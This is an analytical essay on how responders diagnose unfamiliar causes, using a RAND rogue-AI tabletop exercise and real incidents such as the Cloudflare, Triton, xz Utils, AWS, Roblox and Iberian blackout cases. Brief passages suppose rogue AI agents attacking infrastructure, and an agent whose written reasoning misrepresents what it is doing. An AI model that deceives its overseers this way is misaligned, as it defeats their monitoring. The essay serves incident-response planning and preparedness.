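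The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive and disruptive steps. Once they knew that agents were responsible, players in all four sessions wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to restore infrastructure from backups and cooperate with other countries, including China. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

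The exercise can't show whether officials would think of a rogue AI on their own, because RAND invited many of the players for their interest in AI policy and the sessions belonged to a series about crises caused by advanced AI. Smith and colleagues relied on notes of the discussions and didn't estimate how likely the players thought each suspect was to be responsible. The sessions are better evidence of what players would do if they believed each explanation, and of which capabilities they wished they had.

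### From the simulator to the on-call shift

The anesthesia simulator was the only one of these settings where people could act on the problem and learn from the result, as responders do. The problem also had a known answer, so Rudolph could count who got it right. But a doctor who walks into a simulator probably expects something to go wrong, while an on-call engineer has no such warning and has usually seen many harmless alerts. Simulator studies therefore probably understate how often people fail to notice that something is wrong.

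Doctors also have a standard series of steps for each familiar diagnosis, so "finish testing one idea before moving to the next" is clear advice for them. Responders facing a novel cause have to invent the test first. But they work in teams, so one engineer can stay with the leading explanation while another checks a less likely one. This might prevent both fixation and vagabonding, as long as each engineer sticks with their own explanation. Rudolph's study can't show whether this works because it tested doctors individually.

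The document tasks most resemble the part of an outage when responders read logs and other people's reports. In the chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith compared earlier experiments and found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence work differently from other work, which is some reason to expect the same biases in engineers. However, an engineer can often settle a question by running a command, while the analysts could only read more. The advice to keep reading is also poorly suited to an outage that is getting worse. If a responder spent 78 minutes on documents before containing a spreading intrusion, they would be able to explain it better, but it would do more damage in the meantime.

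Deception further limits the comparison. In Whitesmith's experiment, the possibility that a source was lying influenced judgments of credibility more than any other factor. An intruder may delete logs, and an agent's written reasoning may misrepresent what it is doing. A test that would identify a fault involving no deception, such as mucus in a breathing tube or a full disk, can therefore be much less informative about either of them.

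None of these researchers measured how accurately people diagnose an unlikely cause they have not been primed to expect. An AI laboratory could measure this with unannounced drills in which the cause is usually an ordinary fault, sometimes an attack, and occasionally a rogue AI agent. The ordinary faults would be essential, because if every drill were caused by a rogue agent, staff would soon learn to blame one every time.

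## Outage reports in which faults and attacks were mistaken for each other

Real incidents can show how people diagnose a cause that nobody prepared them for, although those who describe the incidents already know the cause. In two well-documented incidents, people suspected an attack when there was none. In two others, they first looked for an ordinary fault, but the cause was malicious software.

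### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, speeding them up and filtering out hostile visitors. On November 18, 2025, it had its worst outage since 2019, and sites including ChatGPT, X and Spotify went fully or partly offline. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, joined the outage call and published a detailed account within a day. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a database change that engineers made at 11:05 UTC.

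The change let users of the database see more of its tables. One of those users was a program that built a list of "features", the traits a machine learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The program's query did not specify which set of tables to read, so after the change it returned duplicate entries. The list grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, but the software on Cloudflare's servers could load at most 200. When the software tried to load the longer list, it crashed and visitors got error pages.

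The program rebuilt the file every five minutes. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query. Cloudflare's whole network could therefore recover and then fail again. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains that the same test of the same service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Eventually every part of the database produced the bad file, and the failure became steady.

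| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the access rules of the database |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach visitors to customers' sites |
| 11:31 to 11:35 | An automated test detects the problem, staff begin to investigate, and an incident call opens |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | The team investigates high traffic and errors at Workers KV, an internal storage service |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and a login service bypass the newer version of the failing software, which reduces the harm |
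| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file triggered the outage |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new files and successfully test an older one |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Elsewhere in the same account, Prince puts the start of the failures at 11:20.

Several things made the engineers suspect an attack. Prince calls the repeated recoveries "very unusual behavior for an internal error". Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it is hosted by another company and does not depend on Cloudflare's systems. Some of the team concluded that an attacker might be targeting both the systems and the status page. In the internal chat, staff worried that this was the latest in a series of traffic floods from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

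In *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely concludes that the team "wasted time looking in the wrong place" and would surely have found the cause much faster if the status page had stayed up. That may be right, but Prince's timeline can't confirm it, because it doesn't record when anyone began or stopped believing in an attack, or how many people worked on that theory. It does show that the team began searching for an internal fault within minutes of the first errors. For a while, that search also focused on the wrong system, Workers KV, which was failing only because of the crashes elsewhere. The measures the team tried there, such as redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, would have made sense against either an overload or an attack.

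The two hours and nine minutes between the first errors and the team's confidence in the true trigger are an upper limit on the time lost to the attack theory, because the engineers would have needed some of that time anyway.

Cloudflare's staff may have privately feared an attack, but they did not announce one. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that early in the outage the company's status page acknowledged "an internal service degradation". Cloudflare therefore had no claim to retract, unlike the Bluesky engineer who blamed an outside company.

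### What each clue was worth

The engineers' clues look less persuasive when each one is judged by its likelihood ratio.

The repeated recoveries were some evidence of an attack, since attackers can send traffic in waves and a broken program usually stays broken. But the network could change state only when a new file arrived, once every five minutes, and a scheduled program is a more natural explanation for that regularity than an attacker. A responder who noticed the pattern could have asked which programs ran every five minutes, though it would have been harder to see at the time, on a graph of errors from hundreds of locations, than it is in hindsight.

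The status page's failure is harder to judge as evidence of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responders gave an attack a 5% chance before they heard about the page. If the page would fail in one in 10 attacks that disrupted Cloudflare and in one in 100 internal faults, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the probability of an attack rises to about 34%. But a large outage sends many customers to the status page, and that traffic alone could overload it. If that happened in one in 20 internal faults, the ratio would be 2 and the probability only about 10%. Prince calls the failure a coincidence and does not explain it.

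SC Media's *Lesson from the Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary by the head of a security company, reports that Cloudflare had blocked a record flood of 22.2 terabits per second in September and that the Aisuru botnet had just hit Microsoft's cloud with one of 15.7. It suggests that Cloudflare's success gave attackers a motive for revenge. Such news is a reason for responders to raise their estimate of the base rate of attacks, but a chat message reminding everyone about Aisuru is not additional evidence. Because Cloudflare had withstood the September flood, an attack that broke its whole network would probably have had to be bigger or of a different kind.

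Cloudflare's servers also slowed down because debugging tools were using up processing power to attach extra information to every error. A flood of attack traffic might slow servers too. But anything that produced errors in bulk would have triggered the debugging tools in the same way, so the slowness gave little reason to suspect an attack rather than a fault.

The database change at 11:05 was also weak evidence at first, because a company this size probably changes something in most half-hour periods, whether or not it is under attack. The change became strong evidence only once someone could connect it to the failing part.

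Network measurements provided the best evidence against a flood. ThousandEyes found that data was reaching Cloudflare without unusual delay or loss, but Cloudflare's servers were returning an error code for an internal failure. A flood big enough to overload the network should have caused delays and losses. The measurements did not rule out an intruder inside Cloudflare, or an attack that exhausted the servers with demanding requests. ThousandEyes published this at 14:30, just as Cloudflare was deploying the correct file, but Cloudflare could have made similar measurements much earlier.

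A discriminating test is one whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. For Cloudflare, the quickest was probably to see whether a failing server crashed under ordinary traffic and to read its crash message. The message did not identify the feature file, and Gergely estimates that better error logging would have saved an hour or two. But it did show that a program had stopped at an error its programmers had not planned for, which is not what an overload usually looks like. The engineers could also have compared the requests that failed with those that succeeded. The failures were concentrated among sites that used Cloudflare's bot detection, and customers on an older version of the software got no error pages. A flood of attack traffic would have been unlikely to produce either pattern.

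Suspecting an attack was still reasonable. Attackers target Cloudflare constantly, two of the symptoms were odd for a fault, and investigating a possible attack did not stop others from looking for a bug. It would have been a mistake to stop looking for a bug or to blame an attacker in public. The company's next major outage, on December 5, 2025, lasted about 25 minutes and again followed its own configuration change, this time made to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole. Cloudflare's engineers should give these two outages at least as much weight as their memory of Aisuru.

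### The Illinois water pump

On November 8, 2011, a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. Two days later, the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, one of the "fusion centers" where US agencies share information about threats, reported that someone at a Russian internet address had broken into the control system and caused the pump to burn out. According to the leaked report, which CityLab's *An Eye on Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure* (2011) describes, the control system had seemingly switched off and on repeatedly before the pump failed.

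The story of a break-in was coherent. The report suggested that the intruder had used stolen login details, and utility staff had reportedly noticed small glitches for two or three months without suspecting a break-in, according to WaterWorld's *SCADA hack blamed for pump failure* (2011). A year earlier, researchers had discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and concern about such attacks had soared since then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs US pours water on the idea*. People similarly suspected sabotage in the first hours of the 2025 Iberian blackout.

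A security consultant summarized the report on a blog and criticized federal agencies for failing to warn other utilities. Newspapers also covered the story. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had "no credible corroborated data" showing a threat, KrebsOnSecurity reported at the time.

ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) gives the official findings. ICS-CERT, the department's response team for industrial control systems, heard about the claim on November 16 and found nothing to support it in the log file it received. In coordination with the FBI, it then sent people to the utility to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs. On November 23 it announced that there was no evidence of an intrusion or of stolen login details, and that there had been no malicious or unauthorized traffic from Russia or any other foreign source. Customers had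 never lost service. The team rejected the attack theory before it had another explanation for the pump's failure, which it was still analyzing.

Such coincidences are common because investigators search many places for oddities after a failure. If an engineer checks 50 unrelated records, and each has a 2% chance of containing something suspicious for innocent reasons, the chance of finding at least one suspicious entry is 64%. Such an entry is therefore weak evidence of the cause unless its timing or content ties it to the failure. The months of glitches were no better as evidence, because a worn-out control system would also produce them.

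A foreign address is also weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. ICS-CERT's phrase "malicious or unauthorized" does not rule out a legitimate login from abroad, for example by a traveling contractor. The center could have called the owner of the login details before reporting them stolen.

The claim continued to circulate after it was corrected. While Homeland Security publicly blamed the Illinois center for spreading unsubstantiated claims, the department's intelligence office was passing the same story to Congress and the intelligence agencies, according to a Senate investigation summarized in Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*. The department later defended its report as a success because it had generated "interest", according to the ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*.

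The Illinois center's case for an attack would be easier to make today. Lyngaas's *Why US water systems are vulnerable to foreign cyberattacks* describes intrusions into water systems in a dozen states, some of which led to drops in water pressure and flooding at facilities. A utility whose pump fails should now give an attack a higher starting probability than was justified in 2011, though wear still causes most pump failures.

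### Triton

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. It relies on Schneider Electric safety controllers, which automatically shut equipment down if they detect a danger such as escaping toxic gas. On a weekend evening in early June 2017, one of the controllers shut down and refinery operations stopped. Engineers attributed this to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after seven days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022).

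The people involved disagree about what investigators checked after the first shutdown, in June. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reported a talk by Julian Gutmanis, who responded to a second shutdown in August. He said the first inquiry had covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity, and he blamed Schneider for the diagnosis. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) printed a statement in which the company replied that it had not been on site. It said the plant had removed the controller's processors and shipped them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting the power had cleared their memory. E&E News, which drew on unpublished documents and interviews, reported that Schneider's specialists did run tests at the plant.

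On either account, nobody found a broken part. This should have counted against a mechanical failure, which is more likely than an attack to leave visible damage, but only slightly, because many hardware faults are intermittent. The processors' memory had been cleared, so they would have looked clean whether or not they had held malicious software. The laboratory's finding was therefore not evidence for or against an attack.

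The plant then restarted and ran normally, which must have seemed to confirm the diagnosis. But the attackers still had access, and Gutmanis says they ran their programs several more times in June and July.

At 7:43 p.m. on Friday, August 4, six controllers failed and the plant shut down again. This time the logs showed that a computer in the operations room had sent new settings to the controllers, although nobody had approved changes for that hour. Someone had an unauthorized remote connection to that computer. The controllers could accept the settings only because staff had left a physical key on each one in the wrong position. Operators had seen warnings about the keys every day and cleared them.

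Gutmanis told the podcaster Rhysider that the plant still described its trouble as "mechanical issues" and wanted a security analyst on the phone only to make sure nothing was wrong. When he heard that there had also been strange logins on a Friday night, he asked to fly out. His team then suspected an employee or a contractor, and he was hardly considering a remote attack.

Small checks changed this. Naser Aldossary, another member of the team, found a folder named after the printer maker HP on an engineering computer and asked the engineer beside him whether the plant had any HP printers. It had none. The folder contained parts of a programming language that had no obvious reason to be there. The team then compared the times at which files had appeared on the computer with firewall records of outside connections, and the matches pointed to a remote intruder. The team had copied the computer's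 contents before the attackers deleted their tools from it.

The August shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory. That estimate looks low for a complex with annual sales above $9 billion, or roughly $25 million a day. The attack could have done far more harm than that, and Gutmanis considered a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide the worst case. A US indictment alleges that the attackers designed the software to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal, and that they set off both shutdowns by accident (U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). If the software had worked as designed, the engineers might have had no outage to investigate.

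In June, nobody knew of a previous attack on a safety system, so the engineers were right to consider one unlikely. But reviewing the login records would have cost little, and missing an attack on the plant's last line of defense could have killed people. By the reasoning behind action thresholds, even a tiny probability of an attack justified the review. It is fairer to criticize the engineers for not having the records reviewed than for not guessing the cause.

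Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 signs left by the attackers before the August shutdown and rates 14 of them as relatively easy to notice. The analysts drew up that list with full knowledge of the attack. They did not count how often the plant produced similar signs for innocent reasons, which an engineer in June would have needed to know. At least one sign was strong even without hindsight, since the plant's antivirus software had flagged a well-known password-stealing tool.

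### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is free software for compressing data, and many versions of Linux include it. In February 2024, someone who called themselves Jia Tan and had spent about two years earning the project's trust planted a backdoor in it, a hidden way into other people's machines through the service that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, exposed it on March 29. There was no outage, and Freund was not looking for an intruder.

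Freund's own accounts differ from the popular story that he noticed logins taking half a second too long. Posting as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote that he had not noticed anything while logging in. He was measuring very small differences in performance, and had made his machine as idle as possible, when he saw the login service using a surprising amount of processing power on attempts that failed immediately, of the kind that automated scanners make all day. A tool that normally identifies the code responsible could not do so. He also remembered an odd error from his automated tests a few weeks earlier, after a software update.

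The half-second login delay came later, when Freund used it as a quick test of whether the backdoor was active. Freund needed one because the backdoor switched itself off in many of the conditions under which an engineer would examine it. A failed login took about 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

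Andres Freund did not suspect a backdoor at first. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he recalls considering several harmless explanations for the unnamed code, such as having forgotten to install some files. At times he thought he had explained one oddity, and then another appeared. Even when it was clear that something was badly wrong, he first blamed the Linux distribution Debian, which packages the software, before tracing the problem to xz Utils itself. He said there was no single point at which he realized it was a backdoor.

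Much like the successful anesthesia trainees, Freund tested each ordinary explanation and moved on when it failed. Unlike them, he also had to deal with someone disguising the cause. The first version of the backdoor caused errors and crashes on some systems, and the person behind it released fixes and discussed the problems with other developers as if they were routine bugs. An engineer is usually right to believe a program's maintainer who says that a strange error is a known bug. Here that explanation was worthless as evidence, because the culprit would have given it whether or not it was true.

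Freund caught the backdoor weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have included it in their main releases, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, so the delay seems to have done little harm. It could easily have been much longer, because on most computers other programs would have hidden the extra processing. Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

### How the errors differed

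| Case | First theory | What made it attractive | What overturned it | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A flood of hostile traffic | Repeated recoveries, a failed status page, recent attacks | Tracing the errors to one file | At most about two hours |
| Illinois pump | Hackers in Russia | An alleged Russian address, months of glitches, Stuxnet | Interviews, inspection and logs | 13 days after the center's report |
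| Triton | A mechanical failure | One failed controller, no known precedent for an attack, a successful restart | A second shutdown and unapproved changes | More than two months |
| xz Utils | A harmless oddity, then a problem at Debian | Plausible technical explanations | Repeated tests on a quiet machine | About five weeks after the first tainted release |

Responders recognized faults mistaken for attacks sooner, partly because nobody was concealing the evidence. Cloudflare's servers went on crashing until someone found the file, so responders kept getting new evidence against which to test the attack theory. An intruder can go quiet, delete tools or switch malicious code off when somebody looks. At Petro Rabigh, nothing prompted responders to question the wrong diagnosis while the plant was running well. A successful restart is good evidence that a service is working again, but it does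 little to distinguish a fault from an attack, since both can stop for a while.

The first theory also tended to match the job of whoever proposed it. A company whose business is blocking attacks suspected an attack, a terrorism center reported a foreign intrusion, and plant engineers looked for a mechanical failure. This fits Weick's argument that specialists notice the problems their specialty can solve. Freund is a partial exception. He was a database developer with little or no security training, and his advantage was knowing precisely how an idle machine should behave.

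The attack theory took up at most part of Cloudflare's two hours. Because of the Illinois report, federal investigators inspected a pump whose failure had not affected any customers, and Congress received false information. The mechanical diagnosis in Saudi Arabia gave attackers two more months inside a plant where they could have killed people. Four cases can't establish how these harms compare in general, but they fit the earlier calculation that a private check for an attack is worth making at a low probability if it takes little effort. They also support a much higher threshold for announcing an attack publicly. The Illinois center could have had its suspicion investigated without circulating a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion".

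### Which cases reach the public

These accounts are a poor guide to how often the first theory in a major incident is wrong, because an incident is more likely to be written about when its first theory is overturned. Cloudflare's 25-minute outage in December attracted far less discussion than its November outage, which responders first mistook for an attack. ICS-CERT wrote that naming an affected utility was "highly unusual" and that it did so only because the false report had already leaked. If the center behind that report had kept its suspicion private, or had first guessed that the pump was worn out, there would have been no bulletin. The June shutdown at Petro Rabigh is famous only because another followed in August.

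An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that in 1,000 serious incidents, responders' first theory is right 950 times and wrong 50 times. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second lead to a detailed public account, readers will see 19 accounts of a correct first theory and 20 of a wrong one. They will think the first theory is wrong about half the time, when the true figure is 5%.

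Retellings then make the reversals seem more clear-cut than they were. People reduce Freund's gradual investigation to a single slow login, and they blame the length of the Cloudflare outage on the attack theory, though how much work went into that theory is unknown. Responders who learn from these simplified versions may wait for a moment of realization that the people involved never had.

The public record also omits attacks that nobody recognized. If an attacker's software never malfunctions and nobody happens to be measuring an idle machine, an attack can remain on file as a mechanical failure or a harmless bug. Nobody can count these cases, so the published ones probably overstate how often responders change their diagnosis and leave out the times they should have but didn't.

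## Outage reports in which the cause was new

Engineers call a cause new for several reasons. They may never have seen certain parts fail together, or a program they know well may fail in a way they didn't think possible. Experts may have considered the failure too rare to matter. Occasionally, the whole system has never failed in a similar way before. The Microsoft engineers who found a new kind of cause in a quarter of their incidents did not distinguish between these degrees of novelty, though some require much more rethinking than others.

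### Amazon Web Services, October 20, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. A program called the Planner regularly made new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently installed them. Each Enactor checked once, before it started installing a list, that the list was newer than the one in use.

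That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. Before it finished, a faster one installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its outdated one, because it had run its check before the new list was installed. The faster Enactor deleted the outdated list as part of its cleanup, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The programs could not repair this themselves.

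Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which process acts first. They know this type of bug well, and each step was routine, so only the combination was new. To bring DynamoDB back, the engineers had to notice that its DNS record was wrong, but they did not have to imagine the combination that caused the error. They had noticed the wrong record by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes into the outage. They had a reason to check DNS early, since an outage in the same region four years before had also begun with DNS errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By 2:25 a.m. they had restored the addresses. AWS does not say when they worked out the race condition, and it mentions no abandoned theories in its summary.

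The recovery set off another failure, for which AWS had no procedure. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, uses manager programs that hold a temporary lease on each physical server. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had been lapsing for more than two hours. When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Customers trying to start a machine got an "insufficient capacity" error, which, taken literally, pointed to a shortage of hardware, although the physical servers were still there.

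Engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected managers. This emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. The engineers had taken an hour and 49 minutes to reach the right remedy, more than twice as long as they took to find the faulty DNS record.

A backlog of network settings then left newly started machines without working connections for a while. Automatic health checks kept failing and passing as a result, and AWS's software kept removing healthy equipment from service. Monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m., and engineers turned off part of the automatic response at 9:36. A team looking for a single cause of the outage could easily have assumed it ended at 2:25 a.m.

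### Roblox, October 2021

Roblox is an online gaming platform with about 50 million daily players. It was down for 73 hours because of Consul, a program that its internal services use to find one another. Roblox had run Consul successfully for a long time but had never seen it fail this way. The company published an unusually frank account of the theories its engineers tried (Roblox, 2022).

At 13:37 on October 28, engineers noticed that one Consul server was under unusually heavy load. Saving data to Consul normally took less than 0.3 seconds but was now taking about two seconds. Staff from HashiCorp, which makes Consul, joined the response early.

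| Theory | What the team did | Result | When the result was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware | Replaced one of the Consul servers | Consul stayed slow | By 16:35, October 28 |
| Too much traffic | Moved to servers with twice as many processor cores | Saving data still took about two seconds | By 02:00, October 29 |
| A bad internal state | Restored a copy of Consul's data from the start of the outage | Consul recovered, then slowed when internal traffic returned | 04:00, October 29 |
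| Too many services reconnecting at once | Cut the use of Consul to essentials, then reintroduced it slowly | Consul failed again under a much lighter load | 02:00, October 30 |
| The new, larger servers | Went back to servers of the original size | No improvement | About noon, October 30 |
| A new feature called streaming | Turned it off | Saving data took 0.3 seconds again | 15:51, October 30 |

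Responders reached the right theory about 50 hours after the first sign of trouble, though the usual search for recent changes could have led them to it on the first afternoon. At 14:00 on October 27, less than a day before Consul slowed down, engineers had turned on streaming for the traffic-routing service and enlarged that service by 50%.

The team had understandable reasons to pass over the streaming change. The system had run well for a day after it, and they had been extending streaming to other services for months. Streaming was also supposed to reduce the load on Consul, so if the team believed that Consul was overloaded, turning streaming off would have seemed likely to make things worse. A wrong diagnosis can make the correct fix seem dangerous. But the team could have reversed the change, and by the evening of October 28 the whole platform was down, so even a modest chance that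 streaming was responsible would probably have justified turning it off as a test.

The earlier attempts at a fix also altered the problem. HashiCorp later explained that under very heavy reading and writing, streaming made many operations wait for a single shared channel. The larger servers made this waiting worse because of how their processors shared memory. The team was right to suspect them, but replacing them did not help while streaming was still on. Responders who remove a suspected cause and see no improvement therefore can't conclude that it was harmless. The restored copy of Consul's data also seems to have left incorrect records that slowed the later repair of the caching system.

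After the team turned off streaming, some of Consul's servers were still slow whenever the others elected them leader. The team had no obvious clue why, so it kept those servers from leading and continued the recovery. All players were back by 16:45 on October 31. HashiCorp found the explanation only in the following days. Consul stored its log in a file that never shrank, and each time it added 16 kilobytes or less, it also rewrote a 7.8-megabyte list of the file's empty space, nearly 500 times as much data.

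Roblox's engineers had poor visibility into their systems throughout the outage because some of their monitoring depended on Consul. They don't report suspecting an attack, whereas Cloudflare's engineers did suspect one in 2025.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

In 2021, engineers at Facebook and Google separately reported that processors can give wrong answers without any warning, though most software relies on this not happening. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021), the Google paper, describes the problem in individual cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions, and calls such cores "mercurial".

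*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem at Facebook that first looked like a bug in an application that stored compressed files, because some files were missing after decompression. Engineers traced the missing files to a step that checked each file's size before decompressing it. The software sometimes calculated a size of zero for files that were not empty, and skipped them. The failures came and went when users reran the same job on a group of machines, so the engineers could not reproduce them reliably.

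Several teams recorded every step on every machine and traced the errors to one machine. Its system logs showed no fault, and if the teams had trusted them, they would have gone back to looking for a software bug. They ran the job on that machine alone, then made the program do one thing at a time rather than several at once. With the program running this way, the errors were no longer random. One of the machine's processor cores, core 59, gave zero every time it calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, which should have been 156 after rounding down. It calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly, as 142.

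This test could distinguish a software bug from a hardware fault. A software bug should appear wherever the same program handles the same numbers, but this error stayed with one core. The engineers still had to find out which instructions went wrong, so they cut a test program from 430,000 lines to 60. They then ran it on other machines and found more faulty processors. That probably did most to make the explanation credible, because it showed that the problem was a kind of fault they could look for, not a peculiarity of one machine.

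Dixit et al. don't date these steps or list the theories their colleagues rejected, but they write that such errors can take months of engineering time to trace. Few responders would trace one in the first hours of an outage, but they could identify the machine producing the errors much sooner and take it out of service.

At Google, the search for a recent change led to the wrong cause. The blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes the engineers' account of a data-processing system that began to give wrong answers after someone changed a basic software library. The change was correct, but it made the servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines had defects that affected those instructions. If the engineers had undone the change and stopped there, the errors would probably have become much rarer, and everyone would have blamed the library. To find the real cause,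 they had to notice that the same few machines kept producing the errors.

An obvious check can also miss some of these faults. One core at Google encrypted data incorrectly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting it, so a test that did both on that core would have found no error. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

### How rare is too rare

Earlier researchers had mostly studied random errors caused by radiation, and Dixit and colleagues say that experiments with artificial faults put the rate of silent processor errors at about one in a million. Facebook's tests found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, which suggests a rate of very roughly one in a thousand. Google would not publish exact figures but reported a few bad cores per several thousand machines. The earlier estimate was clearly far too low, though the size of the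 gap is uncertain because these rates are not measured in the same way.

The chance that a job uses a bad core depends as much on the number of machines as on the rate of bad cores. If one machine in 1,000 has a bad core, an engineer looking at a single misbehaving server should put a bad core well down the list of likely causes. But a job that runs on 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of including at least one with a bad core. Many bad cores would not harm that job, so the chance of a wrong answer is lower. Still, an engineer whose experience comes from single machines could badly underestimate the risk in a large cluster.

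One commenter on the blog post doubted that the cause was new, recalling similar glitches on much older computers, and thought that engineers at the big web companies had not been looking for them. That may be unfair to people who found defects that manufacturers' tests had missed, but a cause that is new to the responders can still be familiar to an engineer who retired years ago.

*ITHICA* (2026), a paper about detecting such errors as programs run, cites a 2023 study of a large population of working processors and another paper that calls silent errors a growing challenge for large-scale machine learning. Google now screens its machines regularly. The company had used software checks against faulty disks and memory since at least 2003, so its engineers already distrusted much of their hardware, but they had to stop trusting the processor too.

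### The Iberian blackout, April 28, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in more than 20 years and the first of its kind. Rising voltage had never before driven a blackout in Europe.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. If they were absorbing reactive power, the voltage then rises further and more generators disconnect.

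ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the official findings, reports that Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 in several provinces a second later. Within 24 seconds of the Granada loss, all the ordinary power lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Nobody could have diagnosed this as it happened, but operators had been dealing with an unstable grid all morning. Significant voltage swings began at 10:30. Power also oscillated between distant parts of the grid. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure for these oscillations, and it worked. It also raised the voltage, but not beyond the permitted range.

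Low voltage during the oscillations, a familiar problem, had meanwhile forced the operators to disconnect some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. This left them less able to handle an unfamiliar problem. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and because staff switch the reactors by hand, there was no time to connect the rest.

Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main transmission lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. According to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators were permitted to switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so a voltage that operators considered acceptable could be high enough to disconnect a power plant.

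The automatic defenses in both countries worked as intended but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when there is too little generation, which helps restore the balance but also lightens the load on transmission lines and so tends to raise the voltage. The grid's last line of defense had been built for a different kind of failure than the overvoltage the panel found, and the panel recommended redesigning it to account for fast voltage changes.

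### The cyberattack theory in Spain

People suspected a cyberattack from the first hours. According to an early analysis from the German university FAU (2025), Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (REE), ruled one out while the exact causes of the lost generation were still unknown. The Spanish and Portuguese authorities also rejected news reports that an atmospheric phenomenon had caused the blackout. On April 29, a Spanish court nevertheless opened a case to determine whether it was sabotage.

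REE may have had good grounds for its denial, but it could not easily verify all of it. It could inspect its own control systems, but the power plants that disconnected belonged to other companies. Six months later, European investigators still lacked some of the data they had requested from Spanish firms, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. REE would have been safer saying only that it had found no sign of an intrusion in its own systems. The court had good reason to keep the question open, because a legal inquiry does not delay the restoration of power.

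According to FAU's analysis, the Portuguese operator, REN, had already given part of the correct explanation when it blamed large voltage fluctuations in Spain for the disconnection of generators in Portugal. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026) reports that Spain's government named overvoltage as the problem in June 2025. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published a factual account that October and its conclusions on March 20, 2026, almost 11 months after the blackout. The panel concluded that oscillations, weak voltage control, badly chosen protection settings and rapid cuts in output had combined to cause the blackout, with no single root cause.

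Neither the panel's online summary nor its press briefing discusses a cyberattack. Their account leaves very little unexplained that an attack could account for. It alone can't rule out that someone deliberately disconnected the plant near Granada, but the grid was so close to its limits that an ordinary fault would have been enough. It would take a good deal of separate evidence to show that someone attacked several companies at once and timed the attack for a morning when the voltage was already unstable.

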